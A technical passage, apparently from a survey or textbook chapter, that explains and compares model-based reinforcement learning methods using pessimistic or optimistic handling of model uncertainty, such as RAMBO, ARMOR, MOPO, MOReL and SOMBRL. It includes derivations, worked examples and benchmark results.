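Neither experiment takes a minimum over the members. When an agent plans against that minimum, adding members makes it more cautious even if the data have not changed. If the members' predicted returns are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 20 is 1.9 below and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. Someone who increases $K$ to represent the uncertainty better therefore also has to decide whether they want the extra caution. If they don't, they can,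 for instance, use a fixed low percentile of the returns instead of the minimum.

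## Training the model itself as the adversary on fixed data

With a fixed dataset, one can train a dynamics model to lower the policy's return while still predicting the recorded transitions well. The model's weights act as the adversary, and the method needs neither hallucinated inputs nor an error band. An ensemble, by contrast, contains only models produced by ordinary training, which does not search for models that are bad for the policy.

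### The problem that these methods approximate

The likelihood-based plausible set keeps every model that fits the log almost as well as the best one. Uehara and Sun also give a version that measures the distance from the maximum-likelihood model $\hat P$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal M}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i),P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)\big)^2\le\xi .$$

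Here TV is the total variation distance, and $\xi$ is proportional to $\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/n$. The constraint applies only to recorded states and actions, so elsewhere a candidate model may predict anything the class $\mathcal M$ allows.

Both versions have the guarantee given earlier, which needs the data to cover only one good policy and in which the shortfall against a rival policy $\pi$ grows with $\sqrt{C/n}$. The exact definition of $C$ is

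$$C=\sup_{P\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,P^*)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,P^*)^2\big]} .$$

In the tabular case, $C$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the rival visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. If the rival spends 20 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 1 per cent of the data, $C$ is at least 20, and the bound is at least about 4.5 times as large as for the policy that collected the data.

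Uehara and Sun state that this optimisation is not computationally efficient. They suggest approximating it with robust value iteration, which is practical for finite tables. But the constraint limits the average squared error over the whole log, so it couples all state-action pairs, and robust value iteration can solve only a relaxation. With 100 equally frequent pairs and $\xi=0.0001$, a model can have an error of 0.01 at every pair, or an error of 0.1 at one pair and none elsewhere. The relaxation allows an error of 0.1 at every pair.

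### Posterior sampling instead of a minimum

Uehara and Sun also propose an algorithm called PS-PO, which has no inner minimisation. It starts from a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. In each round $t$ it draws a new model $P_t$ from the posterior and updates the policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\,A_t(s,a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The advantage $A_t(s,a)$ is the amount by which action $a$ beats the policy's average action under $P_t$. The sampled models agree where data are plentiful, so the updates there add up. Elsewhere the models disagree, which makes it hard for the policy to keep exploiting the same error.

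The algorithm assumes a proper prior over models and subroutines that compute the posterior and sample from it. For neural networks, practitioners have only approximations to both. The guarantee again requires the data to cover only a good policy, but it holds on average over environments drawn from the prior. The guarantee also includes an optimisation error of $4(1-\gamma)^{-2}\sqrt{\ln|A|/T}$ after $T$ rounds with $|A|$ actions. At $\gamma=0.9$ with two actions, the maximum return is 10, and reducing this error to 1 takes about 111,000 rounds.

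The theorem covers the best of the $T$ policies, but the algorithm returns the last one, and nobody can identify the best from the logged data alone. Because the proof averages over rounds, a policy from a randomly chosen round would satisfy the same bound on average.

Like Thompson sampling, PS-PO does not protect against the worst case. Suppose a corridor returns 5, and a shortcut returns 8 or 3 with equal posterior probability. The shortcut's advantage over the corridor averages 0.5 per round, so the policy ends up almost always choosing the shortcut, even though the shortcut's worst-case return is only 3.

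### RAMBO: turning the constraint into a loss

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, kept the minimum and developed an approximate method for neural networks. Their model $P_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, predicts both the next state and the reward. A Lagrangian relaxation replaces the constraint with a price $\lambda$ for breaking it:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_\phi\ R(\pi,P_\phi)+\lambda\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat P,P_\phi)^2\big]-\xi\Big).$$

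RAMBO simplifies this in two ways. It fixes $\lambda$ instead of optimising it, and it replaces the distance from $\hat P$ with the usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood. It also attaches the weight to the return instead of to the data term, so a larger $\lambda$ now means more pessimism:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\lambda\,R(\pi,P_\phi)-\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\ln P_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

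The tolerance $\xi$ has disappeared, so the user no longer sets a confidence level.

Minimising this loss requires the gradient of the return with respect to the model's weights, which Rigter and colleagues derive in the same way as a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\phi R=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\ln P_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\Big].$$

The expectation is over transitions simulated with the current policy and model. $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Descending this gradient makes outcomes more likely if they are worse than expected, whereas a policy gradient makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. The formula does not differentiate through the whole simulated trajectory, so it avoids the products of many factors that can make gradients explode, but it relies on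 estimates of $V$ and $Q$.

For example, suppose an action leads to a good state worth 10 or a bad state worth 0, with no immediate reward. The policy takes the action once, at the start of each episode, and $\gamma=0.9$. The fitted model gives the good state a probability of 0.8, which matches the log. Minimising the loss at $\lambda=0.0003$, with the values of the two states held fixed, gives these probabilities:

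| Share of the log that records this action | Probability of the good state |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 0.27 |
| None | 0 |

The model stays accurate where the log has many examples and becomes pessimistic where it has few. But the loss depends on the action's share of the log, not on the number of observations. In a log of a million transitions, 0.1 per cent is a thousand observations, enough to estimate the probability to within about 0.025, yet the adversary lowers it from 0.8 to 0.27. To match the theoretical set, which shrinks as data accumulate, $\lambda$ would have to fall roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. (RAMBO's own $\lambda$ is on a different scale, because the implementation normalises the advantage terms in each batch, but the data term still depends on shares.)

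For actions outside the log, the loss does not limit how low the predicted reward can go. The only restraints are that the network uses the same weights for all its predictions and that training eventually stops. Rigter and colleagues found that training could become unstable, with extremely negative value estimates, when $\lambda$ was too high.

### Alternating between the policy and the model

RAMBO first fits seven networks in the ordinary way and keeps the five with the lowest held-out error. Each round then starts with simulations of two or five steps from recorded states. The agent makes 1,000 gradient updates to its policy and value functions, using equal amounts of recorded and simulated data. The five networks then receive 1,000 updates that lower $\mathcal L$. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, or two million adversarial updates to the model, and took 24 to 30 hours on half a graphics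 processor.

There is no proof that the alternation converges, just as there is none for a policy and a hallucinated adversary. In addition, the estimates of $V$ and $Q$ come from value functions that the agent trained partly on simulations from earlier versions of the model.

Rigter and colleagues illustrate the process with a one-dimensional task whose dataset contains only actions between $-0.3$ and 0.3. The fitted model extrapolates and predicts the best outcome for actions near 1, so ordinary policy optimisation chooses one of those. After 15 rounds of RAMBO, the model predicts poor outcomes for actions outside the dataset's range, and the policy settles near 0.3, the best action in the dataset.

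Pessimism thus develops gradually, which can help the policy search. In another one-step task, the log covers four separate ranges of actions. COMBO, a method that lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions from the start, sometimes got stuck at a mediocre recorded action because the low values between the ranges kept the policy from reaching the best one. Over 20 seeds, RAMBO earned an average reward of 1.49 and COMBO 1.41, compared with an average of 1.5 for the best recorded action. But gradual pessimism also means that if training stops early, the estimated values of actions outside the log may still be too high.

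### How much the adversarial term contributed

In 2022, Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on twelve D4RL datasets for three simulated robots, Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. The data came from random, partly trained or mixed policies. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 64.4 for MOReL, which penalises model uncertainty. Without the adversarial term, RAMBO averaged 57.9.

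RAMBO's figure uses the best of three settings for each dataset, chosen by testing the policies in the real environment. One of the three has $\lambda=0$, which switches the adversary off, and that setting was best on four of the twelve datasets. When Rigter and colleagues chose the settings from the training data alone, the average fell to 65.5.

The adversary looks less useful in the results for individual settings. With five-step simulations, the twelve scores add up to 740 with the adversarial term and 684 without it. With the term, the scores on two Hopper datasets rose by a combined 102 points, from 47.5 to 92.8 on the log from a partly trained policy and from 36.7 to 93.5 on the log recorded during that policy's training. The total for the other ten datasets fell by 46 points, and the score fell on all four Walker2D datasets. The results varied widely between the five seeds, especially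 on Walker2D, so these figures do not establish that the adversary is harmful there. Comparing it with $\lambda=0$ still seems worthwhile before relying on it.

RAMBO did poorly on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot is rewarded only if it reaches a goal. Across six datasets, RAMBO scored 67 out of a possible 600, while IQL, a model-free method, scored 378. Rigter and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that model-based agents may do poorly because they act too aggressively and hit the walls.

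NEUBAY maximises the average return over an ensemble and scores well on D4RL, which also raises the question of whether the worst case is the right target for such benchmarks.

### ARMOR: the worst case relative to a reference policy

Often an organisation already has a working policy and wants to improve it without risking a worse one. Max-min optimisation does not ensure this, because the policy with the best worst case may do worse than the existing one in the real environment. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore maximise the worst-case improvement over a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

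$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \big[R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P)\big].$$

Their method, ARMOR, uses a likelihood-based plausible set that also takes reward errors into account. Suppose a delivery robot's return depends on an unknown grip $x$ between $-3$ and 3:

| Policy | Return | Worst return | Worst improvement over current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $3+x$ | 0 | 0 |
| Revised | $4+x$ | 1 | 1 |
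| Cautious | 2 | 2 | −4 |

Max-min chooses the cautious policy. If the true grip is $x=1$, the robot then earns 2, although its current policy would have earned 4. ARMOR chooses the revised policy, which earns 1 more than the current one whatever the grip, because the grip affects both returns equally.

The general guarantee holds because the reference policy's improvement over itself is 0 under every model, so the policy chosen for the largest worst-case improvement has a worst-case improvement of at least 0. If the plausible set contains the true dynamics, the chosen policy's real improvement is at least as large as its worst-case improvement, so it cannot be negative. This holds for any set that contains the true dynamics, however large, and does not require the data to cover the reference policy. Too high a confidence level makes the set larger than necessary, which may prevent an improvement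 but cannot make the chosen policy worse than the reference.

If the confidence level is too low, ARMOR can choose a policy that performs worse than the current one. If the plausible set allowed only grips between $-3$ and $-2.5$, the cautious policy would appear to improve on the current policy by at least 1.5, and the revised policy by only 1. ARMOR would then choose the cautious policy, and at $x=1$ the robot would lose 2 compared with its current policy.

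The choice of reference policy also affects the absolute return that ARMOR can guarantee. In the original delivery example, the corridor returns 5 and the shortcut returns either 8 or 1. If the robot's reference policy takes the shortcut, switching to the corridor could lower its return by 3, so ARMOR stays with the shortcut even though it may return only 1. To guarantee performance relative to every policy that the data cover, Bhardwaj and colleagues also require the data to cover the reference. If no other reference exists, a policy trained to imitate the log is the natural choice.

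ARMOR may also fail to repair a policy that exploits an inaccurate model. If the reference policy is optimal under at least one model in the plausible set, no policy improves on it under that model, so the best worst-case improvement is 0 and keeping the reference is already a solution. This is true of a reference obtained by simply optimising the best-fitting model, however unrealistic its predicted return.

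The practical version uses one network for the dynamics and replaces the constraints with weighted penalties, much as RAMBO does. The adversary trains the model and value functions together to make the new policy's estimated value as low as possible relative to the reference policy's. Its learning rate is 1,000 times the policy's, so that it can respond to each policy change before the next.

In 2023, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR on 14 datasets with a reference policy trained to imitate an expert, whose actions were often missing from the logs. ARMOR's policy was no worse than the reference on all 14 and clearly better on five. However, "no worse" meant only that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a weak test. The learned policy also worked by adding a correction to the reference's action, so training started close to the reference.

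### Choosing among sampled models

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, leave the fitted models unchanged and let the adversary choose among them. They start from a belief, a probability distribution over dynamics models. At every simulated step, the method draws $N$ models from the belief, computes the expected value of the next state under each, and continues with the $k$-th lowest:

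$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{P_1,\dots,P_N}\Big[\underset{i\le N}{k\text{-th lowest}}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim P_i,\,a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a')\Big].$$

For a fixed policy, applying this equation repeatedly converges to a unique solution. Choosing the $k$-th lowest value only requires sorting $N$ numbers, so this inner step needs no gradient descent. If all the models lead to equally valuable states, their disagreement has no effect, whereas a penalty on model uncertainty would still lower the reward.

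The values of $N$ and $k$ determine how much weight the bad models get. Suppose one model in ten predicts an accident at the next step. Averaging the models gives the accident a probability of 10 per cent. With $N=10$ and $k=1$, the adversary can choose the accident whenever at least one of the ten draws predicts it, which happens 65 per cent of the time. With $k=2$, at least two draws must predict it, which happens 26 per cent of the time. Increasing $N$ alone makes the agent more pessimistic, and increasing $k$ makes it less so. If both grow in proportion, the choice concentrates around a fixed percentile, whereas a minimum over an ensemble becomes more extreme as the ensemble grows.

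The method draws new models at every step, so pessimism can still accumulate over a trajectory. With $N=10$ and $k=2$, an agent that faces the accident risk at each of ten steps has a simulated chance of about 5 per cent of avoiding an accident. But if the disagreement is about one fixed fact, such as whether a bridge is broken, the belief implies a 90 per cent chance of no accident.

Guo and colleagues used a uniform belief over an ensemble and the same $N=10$ and $k=2$ for all 18 D4RL datasets in their 2022 comparison. Their method averaged 88.2, compared with 85.2 for EDAC, a model-free method tuned separately for each task, and 65.1 for MOReL. The three adversarial methods have nine datasets in common, which exclude the random and expert logs:

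| Method | Average on nine datasets | Choice of pessimism settings |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO with $\lambda=0$ and five-step simulations | 68.6 | Same for all datasets |
| RAMBO | 83.7 | Best of three for each dataset |
| ARMOR | 87.6 | Two weights varied |
| Sampled models, $N=10$, $k=2$ | 96.3 | Same for all datasets |

The figures come from separate papers with different networks and training budgets, so the choice of adversary is not the only cause of the differences. On the same nine datasets, EDAC averaged 93.5 and ATAC, a model-free method that also optimises relative to a reference, averaged 88.0. Methods could therefore score well without training the dynamics model as an opponent.

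### The cost of an unsolved inner problem

The guarantees of Uehara and Sun and of Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that the algorithm finds the worst model for every policy. RAMBO and ARMOR instead take many small gradient steps while the policy keeps changing. Suppose the reported worst case $\tilde R(\pi)$ is never below the true worst case $\underline R(\pi)$ and exceeds it by at most $\epsilon$. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest reported value, then for any rival $\pi$

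$$R(\hat\pi,P^*)\ \ge\ \underline R(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde R(\hat\pi)-\epsilon\ \ge\ \tilde R(\pi)-\epsilon\ \ge\ \underline R(\pi)-\epsilon .$$

An incomplete search thus weakens the guarantee by at most $\epsilon$. By the same argument, ARMOR's new policy may fall below the reference by up to $\epsilon$. In the grip example, an adversary that starts at $x=-2.5$ and barely moves makes the cautious policy look like an improvement, just as a plausible set that is too narrow does. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails if the adversary is far from solving the inner problem.

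Sorting a few sampled models removes this search error but does not guarantee a valid lower bound, because all the samples may be too favourable. On one Hopper dataset, Guo and colleagues found that with $k=3$ the policy scored 106.6 in the simulated game but 90.8 in the real environment.

The algorithms do not reveal $\epsilon$, because a local search cannot prove that no worse model remains.

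## Replacing the inner problem by an uncertainty bonus or penalty

A local search for the worst model can stop too early without anyone noticing. The simplest way to avoid this is to skip the search. The agent instead plans in one average model and, at every simulated step, adds a multiple of the model's epistemic uncertainty to the reward to encourage exploration, or subtracts it to encourage caution. Either way, the agent solves an ordinary planning problem with one known model and a modified reward.

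### From a one-step error to a bound on the return

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) justifies the penalty with a bound on how far the predicted return can differ from the true one. Let $\hat P$ be the average model, $P^*$ the true dynamics, and $V^\pi(s)$ the policy's true return from state $s$ onwards. If the policy runs for $k$ steps in the model and then continues in the real environment, its return equals the true return when $k=0$ and approaches the model's prediction as $k$ grows.

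Raising $k$ by one changes a single transition. Both runs are identical before that transition, and both follow the true dynamics after it. The return therefore changes only by the discounted difference in $V^\pi$ between the next state in the model and the next state in reality. Adding up these changes gives

$$R(\pi,\hat P)-R(\pi,P^*)=\mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^{t+1}\big(V^\pi(\hat s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s^*_{t+1})\big)\Big],$$

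where $\hat s_{t+1}$ and $s^*_{t+1}$ are the modelled and the real successor of the same simulated state.

If the model is calibrated, the two successors are at most $\beta\sigma(s_t,a_t)$ apart. If $V^\pi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant), their values differ by at most $L\beta\sigma(s_t,a_t)$, and so

$$\big|R(\pi,\hat P)-R(\pi,P^*)\big|\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\cdot\gamma L\beta\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

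The right-hand side is a return with $\gamma L\beta\sigma$ as the reward. Adding this term to the real reward gives the agent an upper bound on the true return to plan with, and subtracting it gives a lower bound.

With $L=2$, a band of $\beta\sigma=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the term is $0.9\times2\times0.3=0.54$ per step. If the band is equally wide everywhere, the discounted terms add up to 5.4, so a predicted return of 8 means the true return lies between 2.6 and 13.4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 10, so the upper bound adds no information.

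Yu and colleagues note that $L$ generally cannot be verified from a fixed dataset, so they prefer a version that needs only bounded rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states can differ in value by at most $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, and the term becomes $\gamma h$ times the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. At $\gamma=0.9$, a distance of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.9 per step, almost as large as the maximum reward of 1.

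### Why the bound is loose

The formula adds up the sizes of the errors, regardless of sign. Suppose a robot drives out and back on wheels slightly larger than its model assumes, so that each leg is 0.3 too long. The errors cancel, so the robot ends up where the model predicted. If the reward depends only on the final position, the predicted return is correct, but the penalty is still 0.54 for the first leg and 0.49 for the second.

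The penalty also includes errors that do not affect the reward. A car's state may include the outside temperature, which its model predicts badly but which does not affect braking on a dry road. A penalty based on the error in the whole state would still discourage the car from driving in unfamiliar weather. $L$ is also the steepest slope of the value function anywhere, and the function is less steep at most states.

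The penalised return is usually lower than the exact worst case over the band. The derivation still holds if another model in the band replaces $P^*$, provided that $L$ also limits how fast the values under that model change. The penalised return is then a lower bound on the return under every model in the band, including the worst. A penalty is therefore a further relaxation that avoids the search for the worst model but gives a weaker guarantee.

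### Optimism in finite tables

The optimistic version goes back to R-Max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. R-Max treats a state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it a fixed number of times. In the model used for planning, an unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, that state has a value of 10, so the agent heads for unknown pairs unless known ones are nearly as good. The bonus disappears all at once when a pair becomes known, whereas later methods reduce it gradually as observations accumulate.

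UCRL2 and similar algorithms instead search a set of plausible models for the most favourable one. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every algorithm that builds an optimistic model has an equivalent form that uses dynamic programming with optimistic values. The proof uses Lagrangian duality to turn the limit on model error into a term in the objective.

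The earlier example of one inner step shows the equivalence in miniature. Three next states were worth 10, 5 and 0, the estimate gave an expected value of 6.5, and moving 0.1 of probability from the worst to the best state raised it to 7.5. For a total variation ball of radius $\epsilon$,

$$\max_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')V(s')+\epsilon\,(\max V-\min V),$$

as long as the least valuable state has at least $\epsilon$ of probability to give up. Here the second term is $0.1\times10=1$. The agent can add 1 to the expected value and need not construct the optimistic distribution at all.

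This bonus depends on the values of the next states. If they were worth 6, 5.5 and 5, it would be only 0.1. A bonus fixed before planning cannot use these values, so it has to allow for the largest possible difference, which is 10 in this example, and would still be 1. The example also assumes that each pair's distribution can be chosen separately. Optimistic planning is already tractable in that case, so the bonus makes it simpler to implement but does not remove the hardness of coupled sets.

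Linear-quadratic control has a similar duality. In the Lagrangian method described earlier, part of the multiplier term acts as a bonus by lowering the cost of states and controls about which the data provide little information.

### SOMBRL: a bonus for nonlinear dynamics

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, extend the method to continuous nonlinear systems. In each episode $t$, their agent plans in the mean model $\mu_t$ and maximises

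$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} r(s_n,a_n)+\lambda_t\,\|\sigma_t(s_n,a_n)\|\Big],\qquad s_{n+1}=\mu_t(s_n,a_n)+\omega_n .$$

The agent is greedy at $\lambda_t=0$, and as $\lambda_t$ grows, reducing uncertainty influences its actions more and reward less. A bonus does not require the hallucinated inputs that H-UCRL uses. For a simulated humanoid with 67 state coordinates and 21 controls, H-UCRL would need 88 inputs per step, while a bonus needs 21.

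The main theorem assumes bounded rewards, continuous dynamics and policies, and Gaussian noise of known size. It also assumes that the true dynamics are regular enough for the Gaussian process's kernel, so that the model is calibrated, and that the agent solves the planning problem exactly. The noise takes over the role of the Lipschitz condition, because it blurs the next state and so prevents a small shift in the prediction from causing a sudden change in value. For $p$ state coordinates and noise with standard deviation $\nu$, a sufficient weight is

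$$\lambda_t=\frac{C\,N\,(1+\sqrt p)\,\beta_{t-1}}{\nu},$$

where $C$ is the larger of the maximum reward and the maximum epistemic standard deviation. With this weight, the regret of an episode is at most $2\lambda_t+\lambda_t^2$ times the total epistemic uncertainty along the real trajectory. The weight appears squared because the simulated and the real trajectory may also pass through different amounts of uncertainty.

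Over $T$ episodes, the regret is of order $N^3\,\Gamma_T^{3/2}\sqrt T$, where $N$ is the horizon and $\Gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain. This bound grows with the cube of the horizon, whereas the H-UCRL bound contains a factor raised to the power $N$. The new bound also covers rougher functions. If the information gain grows as $T^a$, it guarantees that the average regret falls to zero for any $a$ below one third, while the H-UCRL bound at 20 steps requires $a$ below 0.048. Sukhija and colleagues prove similar rates for discounted returns over an infinite horizon and for a single continuous run without resets. They acknowledge that an earlier optimistic method has a bound that is better by a factor of about $\sqrt{\Gamma_T}$, but that method requires a search over models.

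The constants are still far from practical values. With $C=1$, $N=20$, $\beta=2$, $\nu=0.1$ and one state coordinate, the weight is 800, and the theorem guarantees a regret below 1 only when the uncertainties along an episode sum to less than about 0.0000016. If the noise is not Gaussian, the proof uses Lipschitz constants, and the weight contains a factor of the form $\bar L^{\,N-1}$, where $\bar L$ measures how strongly the system can magnify a small deviation in one step. The bound for non-Gaussian noise therefore still grows exponentially with the horizon. However, the information gain enters it only as the fixed power $\Gamma_T^{3/2}$, whereas in the H-UCRL bound that power grows with the horizon.

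In practice, Sukhija and colleagues treat $\lambda_t$ as a setting to tune. They set it to 10 in the Gaussian process experiments and used an automatic rule in most of the neural network experiments. The theorem does not cover these choices.

### What SOMBRL achieved in experiments

The direct comparison with H-UCRL covers two small tasks with Gaussian processes: Pendulum, and MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. SOMBRL learned best on both. H-UCRL came second, ahead of greedy planning with the mean model and greedy planning averaged over plausible models. Since both optimistic methods used the same kind of model, Sukhija and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of H-UCRL's larger planning problem. Planning with a bonus also took less time:

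| Setting | Method compared | Its training time | SOMBRL's training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | H-UCRL | 90 min | 30 min |
| MountainCar | H-UCRL | 31.5 min | 13.8 min |
| Neural networks, 100,000 steps | Greedy MBPO | 9.6 min | 13.7 min |
| World model, 100,000 steps | Greedy Dreamer | 42.2 min | 46.3 min |

MBPO trains a policy on a mixture of real and simulated transitions, and Dreamer trains its policy inside a learned world model that can handle camera images. The extra time in the last two rows comes mainly from the ensemble that estimates uncertainty.

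With MBPO as its base, SOMBRL solved sparse-reward versions of MountainCar and CartPole on which the greedy variants failed. It also outperformed them on simulated four-legged and humanoid robots. When learning from camera images, it matched Dreamer on most tasks and clearly beat it on a few, including the Atari game Venture, where Dreamer earned no reward. Penalties on actions made the greedy agent fail, as in the H-UCRL experiments. But Dreamer learned Reacher Hard and Finger Turn Hard faster without the bonus, probably because the bonus caused more exploration than those tasks required.

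The most practical test used a radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking position. With sparse rewards, SOMBRL learned the manoeuvre in 20 real episodes. The greedy version succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay where it was. SOMBRL's weight on uncertainty fell from 0.5 to 0 over the first ten episodes, after which the agent optimised only for reward.

All these experiments used five seeds. The neural-network results show that a bonus beats greedy planning when rewards are sparse or actions are penalised, but they do not include H-UCRL.

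### When the dynamics drift

A bonus relies on the model being uncertain wherever it may be wrong. This assumption fails if the dynamics change, because a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the data lie and not on how old they are. A model fitted to thousands of a car's recorded turns may have low uncertainty about steering even though the tyres have since worn down.

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, add a second term to the error band, proportional to how much the dynamics have changed since the oldest data in use. In the bound on the return, this term is the same for every policy. The best policy under the bonus therefore stays the same, and the only change the algorithm needs is to discard old data. R-OMBRL empties its memory every $H$ episodes, while SW-OMBRL keeps a sliding window of the last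 $H$. Their regret against the best policy for each episode is, up to logarithmic factors and the length of an episode, of order

$$T\sqrt{\Gamma_H^3/H}+\Gamma_H\,H^{3/2}D,$$

where $D$ is the total change in the dynamics over $T$ episodes. The first term falls with $H$ because the model has more data, and the second rises because more of the data are out of date. Setting $T=10{,}000$ and $D=1$ and ignoring $\Gamma_H$, the terms are 3,162 and 32 for $H=10$, and 1,000 each for $H=100$. If the agent never forgets, they are 100 and a million.

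In simulations where the motors gradually weakened, both methods accumulated much less regret than SOMBRL, and they performed about as well as it did while nothing changed. On a real car whose maximum throttle fell from the 14th episode on, R-OMBRL still completed the parking manoeuvre after 30 episodes, but SOMBRL did not. The neural-network versions also periodically mixed fresh random weights into the model and policy, so discarding data may not account for the whole improvement. Iten and colleagues tuned $H$, which is harder to do on a real system whose rate of wear is not known in advance.

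### Learning the uncertainty of values directly

An agent can also explore without a dynamics model by estimating its uncertainty about long-term values. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) presents DEVOTE, an algorithm that does this. It starts from a fixed random function of states and actions and trains a second network to cancel it on the pairs the agent has visited. The remainder is close to zero for familiar pairs and large for unfamiliar ones. A third network learns the discounted sum of these remainders along future trajectories, just as a value function sums rewards. The exploring policy maximises the estimated value plus this sum.

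DEVOTE is thus closer to a bonus method than its name suggests. The remainder measures novelty and does not depend on the reward, so an unfamiliar region attracts the agent even if nothing useful can be there. DEVOTE differs from SOMBRL in taking its local signal from a random function instead of a dynamics model.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks without rewards, where the aim was to visit as many different states as possible, and on two robot tasks with a distant goal. DEVOTE came first on four of the five and matched the best baseline on the other. The only model-based baseline was an adapted version of SOMBRL, which kept the exploration bonus but did not train the policy on simulated transitions, the main reason model-based methods need little real data. The robot tasks ran for 40 million steps, far more than a physical car could complete. The results therefore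 support DEVOTE where simulated experience is easy to generate, but provide little evidence about learning from a few real trials. DEVOTE also has no guarantee on regret or calibration.

### MOPO and MOReL: pessimism on fixed data

MOPO applies the same idea to a fixed log, with the sign reversed. It subtracts $\lambda u(s,a)$ from the reward, where $u$ is an upper bound on the model's error at that pair, and trains a policy by simulation as usual. If $u$ and $\lambda$ are valid, the penalised return never exceeds the true return. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, for any rival $\pi$,

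$$R(\hat\pi,P^*)\ \ge\ R(\pi,P^*)-2\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\hat P,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate the rival's return by up to the penalty, and the agent then subtracts the penalty too. With $L=2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a rival that stays where the error is at most 0.01 can beat the chosen policy by no more than 0.36. For a rival that always acts where the error is 0.3, the limit is 10.8. As with max-min optimisation, the data need only cover one good policy.

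*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead classifies each state-action pair as either known or unknown. A pair counts as known if the total variation distance between the predicted and the true distribution is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. Every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, where the agent receives the reward $-\kappa$ forever. The paper traces this classification to R-Max and its predecessor E³. In R-Max, unknown pairs also lead to an imaginary state, but it is the best possible state rather than the worst.

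If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $\kappa=R_{\max}$ and the planner is exact, the policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$\frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big],$$

plus a term for errors in the distribution of starting states. Here $\tau$ is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the second term is 0.85 if this happens after 30 steps and 11.8 if it happens after five. The first term is 3.6 at $\alpha=0.01$, on a scale of returns from $-10$ to 10. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do much better in general.

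A graded penalty and a cut-off lead to different behaviour when a short unfamiliar stretch separates the agent from a better region. Suppose crossing it takes two steps, each with a model error of up to 0.3, and the region beyond adds 3 to the predicted return. MOPO's penalty is about 1.03, less than the gain of 3, so its agent crosses. If 0.3 exceeds MOReL's threshold, the crossing leads to HALT, so its agent stays where it is.

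The reward at HALT has to be low enough that ending the simulation is worse than continuing. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction but ends the simulation with a reward of 0 instead of a large negative one. If every step has a reward of $-1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, continuing forever returns $-10$, so the policy would favour ending at 0 unless a separate bound on the values prevents it.

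### From the guarantees to the code

Neither guarantee covers the version used in practice. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) describes MOPO's practical penalty as the largest variance that any ensemble member predicts for the next state. This variance estimates the noise in the transition rather than the disagreement between members, so the penalty can be high for a transition that is random but well modelled. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original MOPO experiments tested only this estimate and that later work tested others. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties as ensemble disagreement, which is closer to what the theory requires.

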